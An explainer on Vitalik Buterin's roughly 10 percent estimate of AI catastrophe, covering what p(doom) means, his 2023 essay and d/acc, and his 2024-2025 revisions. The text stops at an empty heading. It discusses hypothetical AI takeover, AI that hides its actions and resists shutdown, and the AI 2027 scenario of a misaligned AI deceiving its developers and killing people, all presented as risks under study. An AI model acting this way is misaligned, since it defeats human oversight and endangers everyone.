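# Vitalik Buterin's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe

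## What p(doom) means and how Buterin came to say 10 percent

Vitalik Buterin, a Russian-Canadian programmer born in 1994, co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central owner). He also writes long essays on technology and government, and *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now* (Roberts, 2023) presented him to Fortune's readers on the basis of that writing. AI is not his profession. He entered the public argument about it in November 2023 with *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), in which he welcomed most new technology but made an exception of AI. On the same day, he put his p(doom) at about 10 percent on the social network X.

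A p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The notation imitates probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of event A. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk. According to Sizzltek wiki's *P(doom)*, a copy of an encyclopedia article from mid-2025, it remained shorthand among the forum's users and AI researchers for years, and something of an inside joke. OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 brought the term to a wider audience. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind modern neural networks, began to warn the public that year, and in December both the New York Times and the business magazine Fast Company explained the term to their readers.

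### What the number leaves open

People who state a p(doom) differ in which outcomes they count, what time frame they use and what conditions they assume, and they often leave some of this unsaid.

People who give a p(doom) do not all count the same outcomes as doom. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, keeps a public *List of p(doom) values*. The group says the term usually refers to AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, but that other people also count a plague from an AI-designed weapon, social collapse after a cyberattack, or a nuclear war that AI sets off. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) likewise uses "doom" as a catch-all for outcomes ranging from human misuse of AI to systems slipping out of control. Some people use an even broader definition. According to *Quick polls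 on AGI doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, many who care chiefly about the very long run would count a future in which AI takes power and human welfare rises quickly, where nobody need die but humanity no longer has a say over what comes next.

The date matters because risk accumulates. A 10 percent chance spread evenly over ten years is a little over 1 percent a year; over a century, it is about 0.1 percent a year. The conditions attached to an estimate can matter more than the date. Some people give the chance of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking), while others also account for the chance that nobody builds it. People also differ in whether they assume that governments will step in.

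Suppose Ana and Ben agree on everything. Both think there is a 50 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2100, a 40 percent chance that it takes over if so, and a 50 percent chance that a takeover kills everyone. To keep the sum simple, suppose also that any disaster follows soon after the building, and that AI cannot kill everyone in any other way. Ana reports the chance of takeover given superintelligence, which is 40 percent. Ben reports the chance of extinction by 2100:

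$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.1$$

Ben's p(doom) is 10 percent and Ana's is 40 percent, even though they have the same beliefs about the world. A third person with those beliefs would say 20 percent if asked about takeover by 2100 without Ana's condition.

Real forecasters' estimates show gaps of this size. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that tests methods of prediction, specialists put existential risk from AI at 3 percent and the risk of an AI catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, at 12 percent. Someone quoting the study could call either number "the experts' p(doom)."

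Some critics would therefore drop the term, as Isaac King argued in a January 2024 LessWrong post titled *Stop talking about p(doom)*. Others treat a stated p(doom) mostly as a social signal that the speaker belongs to the circle of people who take AI risk seriously. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* takes a middle position that seems about right. The commenter objects mainly that the term does not distinguish between takeover, extinction, extinction through takeover and the loss of everything valuable. But the commenter also thinks that anyone working to prevent a takeover should have a rough probability for it and know how it changes with circumstances, such as whether the leading company is responsible and has a few years' lead. On this view, a p(doom) estimate is still useful if it comes with a definition.

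### Where the 10 percent first appears

Buterin's earliest known statement of the figure is his post on X from 27 November 2023. According to the references in the Sizzltek wiki, the post opens with "AI risk 1: existential risk. My p(doom) is around 0.1", or about 10 percent.

The same references date the Fast Company article, which also supports Buterin's 10 percent figure, to July 2023. That would make it an earlier source than the post by four months, but the date is a clerical error. Best of AI's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric* (2023), a digest of the article, dates it to 7 December, ten days after the post.

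It is less clear whether the essay itself contains the figure, because accounts from the time differ. *Vitalik's AI Manifesto* (2023), from the crypto newsletter Bankless, credited the essay with "a 0.1 probability of existential doom". Other accounts suggest the figure was not there. The crypto news site ForkLog, summarising the passage on extinction, reported an estimate of 5 to 10 percent from a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, but none from Buterin. Nielsen's *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) quoted the same passage with cuts, and the excerpts contain no personal estimate. BeInCrypto's *Vitalik Cautions Over AI Totalitarian Future, Offers Alternative Approach* reproduced a chart from the essay in which Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had plotted various people's estimates of the probability that AI will kill everyone "or do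 something almost as bad". Most likely, Buterin cited other people's numbers in the essay and gave his own only on X, where Bankless picked it up.

ForkLog's statement that "a large majority" of researchers put the chance at 5 to 10 percent also needs correction. Survey figures of this kind are medians, and PauseAI gives the 2022 median as 5 percent. That means half the respondents answered 5 percent or less, but a great many could have answered near zero and a good number above 10 percent.

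### What it covers

The words "AI risk 1" suggest that Buterin was going through a list, and the headings of his essay suggest what was on it. The first is "Existential risk is a big deal". Later headings cover whether people would want to live in a world with superintelligent AI even if they survived it, and the danger that AI lets a few rulers watch and control everyone. In the first part, as Nielsen quotes it, Buterin worries that AI "could literally cause human extinction". He then offers people who do not fear "literal extinction" other reasons to be scared.

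If the post follows the same plan, the 10 percent is mainly about extinction. It would leave out futures in which humans survive as pets of machines or a dictatorship uses AI to make itself permanent. Many people would call either of those an existential catastrophe, and by their definition Buterin's total should be higher than 10 percent. This is an inference from an essay's layout, though, and he may have had a looser definition in mind.

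Other people's descriptions of the figure don't settle what it means. In 2024 Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reminded Buterin of his 10 percent and described it as covering "a terrible outcome from AI, like extinction". Buterin didn't dispute the description and gave a new, slightly lower number. "Like extinction" could include outcomes that are nearly as bad, and it is hard to say how many. A few minutes later Wiblin treated the same number as the chance of ending up with "rogue AI on the path that we're on now". That changes the outcome from extinction to loss of control and adds the condition that the world carries on as it is. Buterin didn't object to that either. Accepting an interviewer's paraphrase in conversation is weak evidence of what somebody means, and these two paraphrases don't match.

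An older version of PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* has a note under Buterin's name that reads "Specifically means AI takeover". A later version keeps Buterin but drops the note. Takeover and extinction overlap, but either could happen without the other. Machines could rule over living people, or people could kill everyone with an AI-designed virus without any machine taking control. Someone who shared Ana and Ben's view that half of takeovers leave survivors might put the chance of takeover at 10 percent and the chance of extinction at 5 percent.

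Buterin gave no time frame in the opening of the post or in his answer to Wiblin. His 10 percent could cover the next twenty years, this century or all of the future, and each would imply a different yearly risk. He also didn't say whether he was assuming that someone builds superintelligence, so the natural reading is that he wasn't, and that the 10 percent already allows for the chance that nobody does.

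### Other people's estimates

Buterin's number is neither very high nor very low among the published ones, but few of them measure quite the same thing.

| Who | Estimate | When | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin | about 10% | November 2023 | "Existential risk"; no date or condition | Sizzltek wiki |
| AI researchers, in a survey | mean 14.4%, median 5% | Autumn 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment within 100 years | Sizzltek wiki |
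| Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | over 95% | December 2023 | Existential catastrophe; no date recorded | Sizzltek wiki |
| Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta | under 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wiping out humanity, which he thinks less likely than an asteroid doing so | Sizzltek wiki |
| Geoffrey Hinton | over 50% on his own view; 10–20% allowing for other people's | June 2024 | Existential threat; no date recorded | Sizzltek wiki |
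| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | Things going "really, really badly"; no date | Axios |

The survey has the clearest question of the six, and Buterin's estimate falls between its median and its mean. A minority of very high answers pulls the mean well above the median. PauseAI gives medians of 5 to 10 percent for 2023, depending on how the question was worded. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, interviewed for Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, objected that some questions told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task. He argued that, given that assumption, almost any result could support alarming conclusions. His objection is weaker for the hundred-year question in the table, which doesn't include the assumption. The survey's organisers concede that knowing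 a technology well doesn't make a person good at forecasting, and this applies to Buterin as much as to their respondents.

Estimates depend at least as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential security, most of them prominent in AI safety or neighbouring fields, gave a median probability of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That is five times the researchers' median on nearly the same question. Two years of fast progress in AI may explain some of the gap, but people who think the danger is large are also most likely to work on it and attend such a summit.

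Hinton's estimate varies, as do descriptions of what it measures. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes him putting the risk at "more than 50 percent". He has explained that he usually says 10 to 20 because other people whose opinions he respects think the danger is smaller. Axios reports the lower range as the chance that AI causes human extinction, while the older PauseAI list described his estimate as the chance of extinction within 30 years without regulation. Buterin has not said whether his 10 percent is his own reading of the arguments or an average that includes other people's, which could make a big difference for someone outside the field.

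Different definitions don't explain all the variation in the table. They changed the answer by a factor of four in the example of Ana and Ben, but Yudkowsky's number is more than nine thousand times LeCun's. Yudkowsky's claim is conditional, as in the title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but LeCun would reject it even with the condition included. Among properly defined estimates, the one most like Buterin's comes from the Australian philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) put the probability of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years at one in ten.

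Until 2026 these comparisons interested mainly people who followed AI closely. Early that September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in a public post that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing all humans within the next decade. Axios reported that many people took the post for either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios responded that Hinton, Amodei and Elon Musk had been giving similar numbers for years. Its explainer for newcomers, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), ran the same day and cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that existing systems could not cause a loss of human control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown.

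Hubinger's figure looks like Buterin's but is much more alarming, because it covers only the death of everyone, and only within ten years. If Buterin's 10 percent refers to a century, Hubinger's yearly risk is at least ten times as high.

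## The 2023 essay: why AI might end humanity, and the case for defensive technology

Two public arguments about technology were already under way when Buterin published the essay. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto", in which he called for markets to build more technology and attacked what he saw as an ideology of stagnation. In November the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave so little explanation that employees threatened to quit en masse. Much of the quarrel was about whether OpenAI was moving too fast. Buterin told Wiblin in the 2024 interview for 80,000 Hours that the OpenAI affair was one of his reasons for writing. He wanted to make sure that his beliefs about cryptocurrency and about AI didn't rest on contradictory assumptions.

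Fortune (2023) described the 10,000-word essay as a response to Andreessen, and its tone is friendly. Buterin illustrated his position with three versions of a cartoon of a traveller on a road. In the accelerationists' version, a bear is chasing the traveller and the only road leads to a bright castle, so all that matters is speed. In the anti-technology version, the bright castle is behind the traveller and a dark one lies ahead. Buterin's own version keeps the bear but adds a fork in the road, with one branch leading to a bright castle and the other to a dark one.

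### The cost of delay

The argument starts from a chart of life expectancy since 1900. Both world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward are visible as dips, but the overall rise is much larger. Buterin concludes that even a decade of delay would do great harm. He gives no figure, but a rough one can be worked out from the 60 million or so deaths each year. A medical advance that prevented one in a hundred of them would save 600,000 lives a year, so delaying it by ten years would mean six million more deaths.

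Buterin admits that technology has also done damage, above all to the climate. He argues that one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one fixes, provided people make a deliberate effort, as governments did when they agreed to protect the ozone layer. This record is less reassuring about AI. People had decades to notice smog and thinning ozone, measure the harm and try out remedies, but they would have no second chance with a technology that killed everyone the first time it went badly wrong. Buterin would probably agree, since this is close to his own reason for treating AI as an exception. But it also weakens his case for defensive technology, because nobody can test a defence against superintelligence until a superintelligence exists.

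### A tool or a new species

Buterin thinks AI may belong to a small class of events that includes humans overtaking monkeys and multicellular life overtaking single cells. People who dismiss the danger usually class it with the printing press, the telephone and other inventions that alarmed people and turned out well. The many false alarms about inventions suggest that AI will be fine, but the few cases of one kind of creature overtaking another often went badly for the weaker one.

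In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked how anyone could tell which class is right. Buterin conceded that AI had so far "absolutely been a tool", but based his case on the trend that AI keeps passing tests people propose as proof of something uniquely human, including, in his view, the Turing test. This trend is good evidence that AI will match people at more and more tasks, but it doesn't show that AI's aims will conflict with theirs.

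Buterin's argument about an AI's aims relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to gather resources and protect itself. The Earth is full of resources, and humans are a predictable threat to the agent's safety. Developers could try to give the AI a goal of loving and protecting people, but he says nobody knows how to do this in a way that won't fail in the first unexpected situation. He argues that a superintelligence that turned on humanity might leave no survivors, even on Mars, whereas climate change, an artificial pandemic or a nuclear war would leave islands of civilisation to rebuild from.

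This passage bears most directly on Buterin's own 10 percent estimate, although that figure doesn't appear in it. He compares the 2022 survey's estimate to a person's chance of dying from injuries and other non-biological causes. He also calls the hypothesis speculative and warns against stories with many steps, though he credits this one with surviving more than a decade of scrutiny.

These arguments don't show why the probability should be 10 percent rather than 2 or 40. To show that, Buterin would have to estimate the probability of each step: that someone builds superintelligence, that its goals then conflict with human survival, and that people then fail to stop it. Fairly small disagreements about these steps produce very different values of p(doom). If each step has a 46 percent chance given the ones before it, the total is about 10 percent. With 60 percent for each step it is 22 percent,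 and with 30 percent it is under 3.

But even a low estimate makes AI an exception to his rule about delay. With 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, far more than the six million people who would die because medicine was delayed.

### Living as pets

Buterin then asks whether people who survived would want the future they got. When he asked people which fictional world with superintelligent AI they would like to live in, by far the most common answer was the Culture of Iain Banks's novels. Humans in the Culture live comfortably for centuries, but AIs called Minds are in charge, and Buterin thinks the humans are in effect their pets. He doesn't expect a Star Trek arrangement, where humans command the computers, to last. He compares it to an adult being legally the slave of an eight-year-old, and suggests the adult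 could probably talk the child into signing a release. He also expects civilisations that let machines make the decisions to outcompete those that don't.

Nielsen objects that chess is very competitive and computers are vastly better at it, yet humans still run the game and show no sign of losing the world championship to machines. The example is weaker than it looks, because the rules of chess keep computers out of human tournaments and spectators want to watch people play. A company or an army that could win by handing its decisions to a machine faces no such rule unless a government makes one.

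In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin wondered whether being looked after would be so bad, since he had enjoyed his childhood without understanding what the adults were doing. Buterin replied that many people would choose a harsh life as a lion over a peaceful one as a sheep, and gave the example of multimillionaires who don't retire. Wiblin suspected that they are just more visible than people who are happy with a quiet family life.

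### Permanent rule by a few

Humans could also use AI to dominate other humans. Rulers have limited attention, so they have always needed subordinates, who may be lazy, merciful or disloyal. AI could remove that need. OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin fears that similar tools would let a 500-person elite, or even a five-person board, keep tight control of a country. He told Wiblin that the Russian authorities already let some protests go ahead, identify the participants with cameras and facial recognition, and come for them days or months later. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd or start a war, but an army of robots wouldn't provide that check. With enough surveillance, opponents would have nowhere to regroup, and the regime could last forever.

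Nielsen accepts the point about robot armies and wars, which he had largely missed before reading the essay. He is puzzled, though, that Apple, Google and Microsoft aren't much worse than they are, since they know far more about him than the Stasi knew about East Germans. The means of control evidently don't produce tyranny by themselves. But what Buterin fears could still happen if just one bad ruler got hold of them and nobody could remove that ruler afterwards.

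Permanent dictatorship, like life as pets, counts toward p(doom) only if doom includes more than extinction. The risk of dictatorship can grow as AI becomes easier to control. In *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, a LessWrong user describes changing their mind after hearing the interview. They now expect developers to build AI that follows its owner's instructions, because that is easier and more tempting than giving it good values of its own. If they are right, people could control superintelligence and still end up under a dictator.

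Buterin offered some evidence that others share the fear. On three platforms, he asked whether people would rather see one group monopolise highly advanced AI with a decade's head start, or see it delayed by a decade for everyone. The monopolist was a corporation, a government or a multinational body. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven. Buterin conceded that each poll was small but thought the uniform result made up for it. Nielsen pointed out that Buterin's followers tend to want alternatives to state-run currency, so it is unsurprising that they dislike central control. Using three platforms doesn't help much if the same sort of people follow him on each. The polls also forced a choice between monopoly and delay, leaving out many competing developers as an option.

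### Defensive acceleration

Buterin concluded that too many plans to save the world involve giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best. His alternative, d/acc, is to speed up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. The name is adapted from e/acc, or effective accelerationism, whose supporters want technology, including AI, to advance as fast as possible. The d stands for defensive, decentralized, differential or democratic. The rest of the essay is mostly about this remedy, which a reader could accept with a p(doom) of zero. Buterin says the philosophy holds up even if fears about AI turn out to be largely unfounded.

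The idea of favouring protective technologies predates Buterin's essay. In separate notes, Nielsen quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of differential technological development, which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards posed by other technologies. Buterin mostly emphasises speeding up beneficial technologies, and adds a political argument about the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to protect.

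His main example is Switzerland, where cantons hold much of the power and referendums settle major questions. He credits this to skilful politics and to the mountains, which made the country hard to invade. On the open Eurasian steppe, by contrast, people had to conquer or submit. A few chosen countries can't establish that defensible terrain leads to this kind of government, and Afghanistan, which is also mountainous, is a counterexample. His argument that protection can replace coercion is more convincing. Faster vaccine development gives governments less reason to restrict people who might spread a disease, and secure computers give them less reason to invade everyone's privacy to catch hackers.

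Buterin divides defensive technology into four fields:

| Field | Example | How it protects people |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical defence | Starlink satellite internet | Keeps people connected when an attack destroys cables and masts, as in Ukraine |
| Biological defence | Air filters and ultraviolet light | Remove viruses from indoor air before people breathe them in |
| Cyber defence | Zero-knowledge proofs | Let someone prove a fact, such as being a citizen, without revealing who they are |
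| Information defence | Community Notes on X | Attach corrections that users with opposing politics both find helpful |

Buterin gave Wiblin the example of someone releasing a virus that kills 45 percent of those it infects and spreads from each infected person to 18 others. He guesses that clean indoor air could cut the 18 to nine or fewer. At nine, one case would lead to 729 new ones in the third round of infection, instead of 5,832. The virus would still spread, so he pairs clean air with early detection in sewage and nasal vaccines that local workshops could make within days.

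Community Notes shows how he hopes to fight falsehood without an official judge of truth. In simplified form, its algorithm assumes that

$$\text{rating} \approx \text{user's friendliness} + \text{note's helpfulness} + (\text{user's polarity} \times \text{note's polarity})$$

and looks for the values that best fit everyone's votes. If only one political side likes a note, the last term explains the votes and the note's helpfulness stays low. If both sides like it, polarity can't explain that, so helpfulness goes up and X shows the note. Buterin admitted in the 80,000 Hours interview that some notes about the war in Gaza had appeared only after a day, when people had already formed their opinions.

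Defensive technologies are often hard to identify. Nielsen notes that many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive, and that a country can kill people by withholding a vaccine. He also asks who will pay. Safety benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it, so markets supply too little, and he says the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin offered no general answer in the essay. By the time the interview came out, though, the startup incubator Entrepreneur First had launched a programme inspired by the essay for companies building defensive technology, with an option to invest $250,000 in each. In *d/acc*, published a year after the essay, Buterin (2025) reported progress on verifiable open-source vaccines and on zero-knowledge proofs in government identity systems.

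The other common criticism was that filters and vaccines would help if there were fifty years to prepare, but not if there were only five. Buterin replied that he puts some probability on five years, some on fifty and some on five hundred, and wants work suited to each.

### Whether defence can keep up

The offence-defence balance also affects the size of the risk, since AI is more dangerous in a world where attackers have the advantage. The computer scientist Wei Dai, whose argument Wiblin put to Buterin, expects AI to speed up research in every direction at once. A single discovery that favours attackers strongly enough could then be fatal. Suppose there are twenty lines of research, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of producing a weapon that kills everyone. The chance that at least one does is

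$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

Buterin answered that strength in one field can make up for weakness in another. Cannons defeated castles, but it isn't clear that war as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. Good cybersecurity would also rule out every scenario in which an AI takes over by hacking. In the sum above, this amounts to lowering the 1 percent for each line. If that fell to 0.2 percent, the total would be about 4 percent. He was more worried about the transition, when sudden advances upset old balances, and he was open to the possibility that some fields would have to slow down.

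His answer works only if the defenders survive long enough to use their other strengths. On 30 November 2023, Nielsen added an update to his notes about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilisation and that almost anyone could make once they knew how. If such recipes exist, he thinks the only sensible protection is not to discover them, and d/acc offers no guidance on how to avoid discovering them. Nobody knows whether they exist, so this is a large uncertainty in anyone's p(doom).

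Attackers may also have the advantage in manipulation. Wiblin suggested that machines can defend against other machines because programmers can fix a flaw as soon as they find it, but they can't fix people's weaknesses the same way. A manipulator can also see what works from how people behave, while a defender must first teach an AI to tell manipulation from honest persuasion.

Buterin proposes putting protective software between people and the internet. Some cryptocurrency wallets already simulate a payment and show the user the result before it goes through. He thinks companies will build such software only if their income depends on keeping users satisfied in the long run. The approach is well suited to preventing theft, because users and wallet developers agree on what theft is. Software that screened arguments would need a standard for which ones were fair, and whoever controlled the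 software would be well placed to manipulate the user.

### Many AIs, or a merger with humans

Buterin calls superintelligence the "elephant in the room" and concedes that his four fields don't deal with it. One option is a single international project that builds it first and keeps others from doing so. He thinks people don't trust anyone with that much power, and wonders whether an outright ban on the most advanced research might be more popular.

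Opponents of a single project usually prefer a balance among many AIs, so that none can dominate. Buterin likes the aim but doubts that the balance would hold. Ethereum's developers wanted no single program to run most of the network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from over 70 percent to under 45, but this took deliberate effort, and he expects the pressure towards monopoly to be much stronger with self-improving AIs.

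The reason he gave Wiblin has to do with rates of growth. If capability grows exponentially, an AI that is 10 percent ahead stays 10 percent ahead. If it grows faster than exponentially, the lead widens. Suppose capability x grows according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^p$$

If p is 1, growth is exponential and the ratio between two AIs never changes. If p is 2, an AI that starts at 1.1 against a rival's 1.0 is 83 percent ahead at time 0.8 and has eleven times the rival's capability at time 0.9. If p is below 1, the ratio shrinks as the rival catches up. The disagreement is therefore largely about p, or how much each gain in intelligence helps to produce the next.

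Nielsen shares Buterin's doubts, because information businesses often end with one winner. Millidge (2026) argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that a balance is more likely, citing diminishing returns to intelligence, physical limits on hardware and narrow gaps between competitors. If he is right, a takeover by one AI is less likely than Buterin feared, though several AIs could still push humans aside together. Buterin says that even a stable balance would leave people as pets.

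His preferred solution is for humans to become superintelligent themselves. People would begin with AI tools that they steer at every stage, such as an image editor in which the artist and the AI take turns. Brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals directly between a brain and a machine, would come later, and eventually people might copy their minds onto computers. He argues that this could be safer, since humans would stay involved in each decision, and that it gives developers something to build instead of just telling them to stop. In March 2026, *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (Buterin, 2026) still called for AI that serves as "a bicycle for the mind".

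In his case for merging, he writes that someone will eventually build superintelligence unless a world government can stop every small group with a few powerful chips. So whether his 10 percent p(doom) assumes that someone builds it should make little difference in the long run, although it could make a large difference over a few decades.

Merging with AI may come too late, because Wiblin expects human-level AI well before brain interfaces are good enough, and *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI* makes the same prediction. Wiblin also doubted that a merged human could compete, and compared the idea to building a plane around a bird, which would only slow the plane down. Buterin replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that flight is easy to specify, while intelligence includes politics and deception, for which evolution has prepared humans well. He added that developers already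 build AI around humans, in a sense, by training it on what people have written and filmed. That explains why human minds are useful now, but not why they would stay useful once AI had learned all it could from them. Buterin granted that competition might eventually favour minds that were less and less conscious.

People could also lose what they value during the merger. Someone who wants to preserve human values might sensibly start with human lives as they are and avoid damaging them, rather than alter brains and hope the values survive. Buterin accepts that reading and writing to people's minds is dangerous and irreversible, and wants open-source developers to lead the work instead of closed companies. Nielsen doubts that this would give most people much control. He could in principle change his open-source web browser, but in practice he uses it as its makers supply it.

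## How the figure moved: 8 or 9 percent in 2024, 12 percent in 2025

Buterin first revised his estimate in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. When Wiblin asked whether he would still say 10 percent, Buterin said he had probably moved down slightly, to "maybe 9%, maybe 8%". His main reason was that AI seemed to be advancing more slowly than many people had expected.

### Why he went down in 2024

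Buterin felt that AI made a smaller leap from March 2023 to March 2024 than in the year before. Early in 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, had begun telling people they were its enemies, and many of them realised for the first time that AI could be frightening. He saw Sora, a video generator that came the following year, as a more ordinary step. He concluded that the fastest scenarios, in which everything goes wrong within five years, had become less likely.

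Slower AI progress doesn't necessarily lower p(doom). If superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, a delay only postpones the disaster, and an estimate with no deadline shouldn't change. The delay helps if people use the time to prepare, and Buterin thinks they would. In *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), a reply to a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, he wrote that its arrival would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty.

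His impression of a slowdown didn't hold up for long. In the same reply, Buterin noted that the length of tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling roughly every seven months, or more than tripling each year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits the AI 2027 scenario with predicting that coding agents, AI systems that write software with little supervision, would rise and quickly take over in early 2026. The blog's writer, Scott Alexander, helped write the scenario, so he isn't a neutral judge of it, but the agents did arrive. Buterin may have been right about the single year he described, but that year was a poor guide to the next two. Anyone who lowered their p(doom) in 2024 because progress seemed to be slowing should have raised it again by 2026.

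He also suggested a cause for the slowdown. People used to spend $100 on training a model, he said, and now they understood that they could spend a billion. He called this "a one-time leap that cannot be replicated again". Wiblin objected that GPT-4 had cost about $100 million, far less than a large technology company could afford, but granted that another hundredfold increase would be a serious matter. Buterin acknowledged that budgets might eventually reach a trillion dollars and that specialised chips could help.

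He was right that budgets couldn't grow that much again. Going from $100 to $1 billion multiplies the budget by ten million, and doing that again would cost ten quadrillion dollars, nearly a hundred times what the world economy produces in a year. But AI kept improving quickly instead of slowing down as he expected. Either much smaller increases in spending were enough, or progress came from other sources, such as better training methods.

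Another possibility was that companies were taking more care, and that if nobody had ever worried about AI safety, GPT-4.5 would already be out and would be significantly scarier. Buterin saw some signs of this but said he wasn't convinced. Wiblin suggested that after the Bing episode, companies were worried about what their products might do in public. That worry gives a company a reason to fix a rude chatbot, but much less reason to hold back a capable model that behaves well with customers.

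Finally, Buterin was encouraged that AI risk was "not an obscure nerd interest anymore". He had mixed feelings about how this had happened, because the subject had also become deeply polarised. He thought Google's Gemini model had turned many people against the idea of "safety" by stretching the word's meaning. Public awareness reduces the risk only if it changes what companies or governments do, and he didn't say how much he expected it to.

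### Accepting the timeline but not the ending

AI 2027 came out in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher whose own p(doom) is 70 to 80 percent. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds superhuman AI by 2027 while racing a Chinese rival, DeepCent. In one of the two endings, OpenBrain wrongly believes that its AI has the aims the company intended, and by 2030 an AI called Consensus-1 controls the world and has killed almost everyone.

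Buterin expects superintelligence later than 2027. He calculated that if the seven-month doubling continued without limit, AI could work alone for the equivalent of a human career by the mid-2030s. His date is consistent with a career of about 80,000 working hours, which is just over 15 doublings, or about nine years, from a two-hour task in mid-2025. He also mentioned the sceptics' view that AI matches patterns and that original thought may need techniques nobody has begun to develop. Kokotajlo replied that he and his co-authors didn't expect things to go quite that fast either, and regretted ignoring a colleague who wanted to call the scenario "AI 2028".

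For the sake of argument, though, Buterin accepted the scenario's dates and challenged its ending. He objected that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029 in the same scenario. If technology improves that much, he argued, people should be much harder to kill.

His longest example is the biological attack. In the scenario, Consensus-1 releases a dozen viruses that spread silently through major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours and drones kill the survivors. Buterin proposed stopping the spread with three measures. Cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a stronger immune response in the airways by a factor of 1.5:

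$$4 \times 3 \times 1.5 = 18$$

He gave the combined reduction as "perhaps 10-20x" and said it would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, and an outbreak stops growing when that number falls to 1. Starting from 18, that takes an 18-fold reduction, which is within his range. A 10-fold reduction would leave 1.8, and measles would still spread. The multiplication also assumes that almost everyone has all three protections.

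An engineered virus would be harder to stop than measles. The warnings work only if a test can recognise the infection, and PCR tests detect known genetic sequences. Buterin wants sensors that continually monitor the environment for unfamiliar viral sequences, so that a virus spreading without symptoms could be detected before it reached everyone. He admitted that his biological defences don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules), but he thought neither would give the AI a sudden, clean victory.

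Buterin said such a war would be extremely dangerous whatever humans did, and he didn't claim they would win. But he thought a high chance of partial failure could deter an AI that already held a powerful position and had a lot to lose. This is a reasonable point about an AI that must act soon, but a patient one could wait until it had a better plan.

These defences would fail if the AI could switch them off, so he next considered hacking. Buterin expects defenders to have the advantage in the end, though many security professionals think attackers will always find a way in. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would find many flaws at first, but once such tools were widely available, developers could use them to fix flaws before releasing software. He expects some bugs to survive in unimportant programs, and where it is hard to say exactly what a program should do. He doesn't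 think either exception applies to the systems that keep people alive.

Part of his evidence is a chart of falling bug rates in carefully written software, which he took from a survey compiled by an AI research tool. That is weak evidence for a forecast about superintelligence. His better argument starts from the scenario itself, which includes a hundred million superintelligent copies, each thinking 2,400 times as fast as a person. If they couldn't write secure code, he said, then superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes. But the copies might be able to write secure code and choose not to.

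The AI could also persuade people that they didn't need defences. Buterin wants everyone to have a personal AI, running on their own device and loyal to them, that warns them about manipulation. Taiwan's Message Checker app, which scans messages on the user's phone, is an early example. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an AI only slightly less capable. He conceded that getting everyone to use such tools by 2027 would be very difficult, but thought that protecting politicians, civil servants and key programmers might be enough.

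### Who would build the defences

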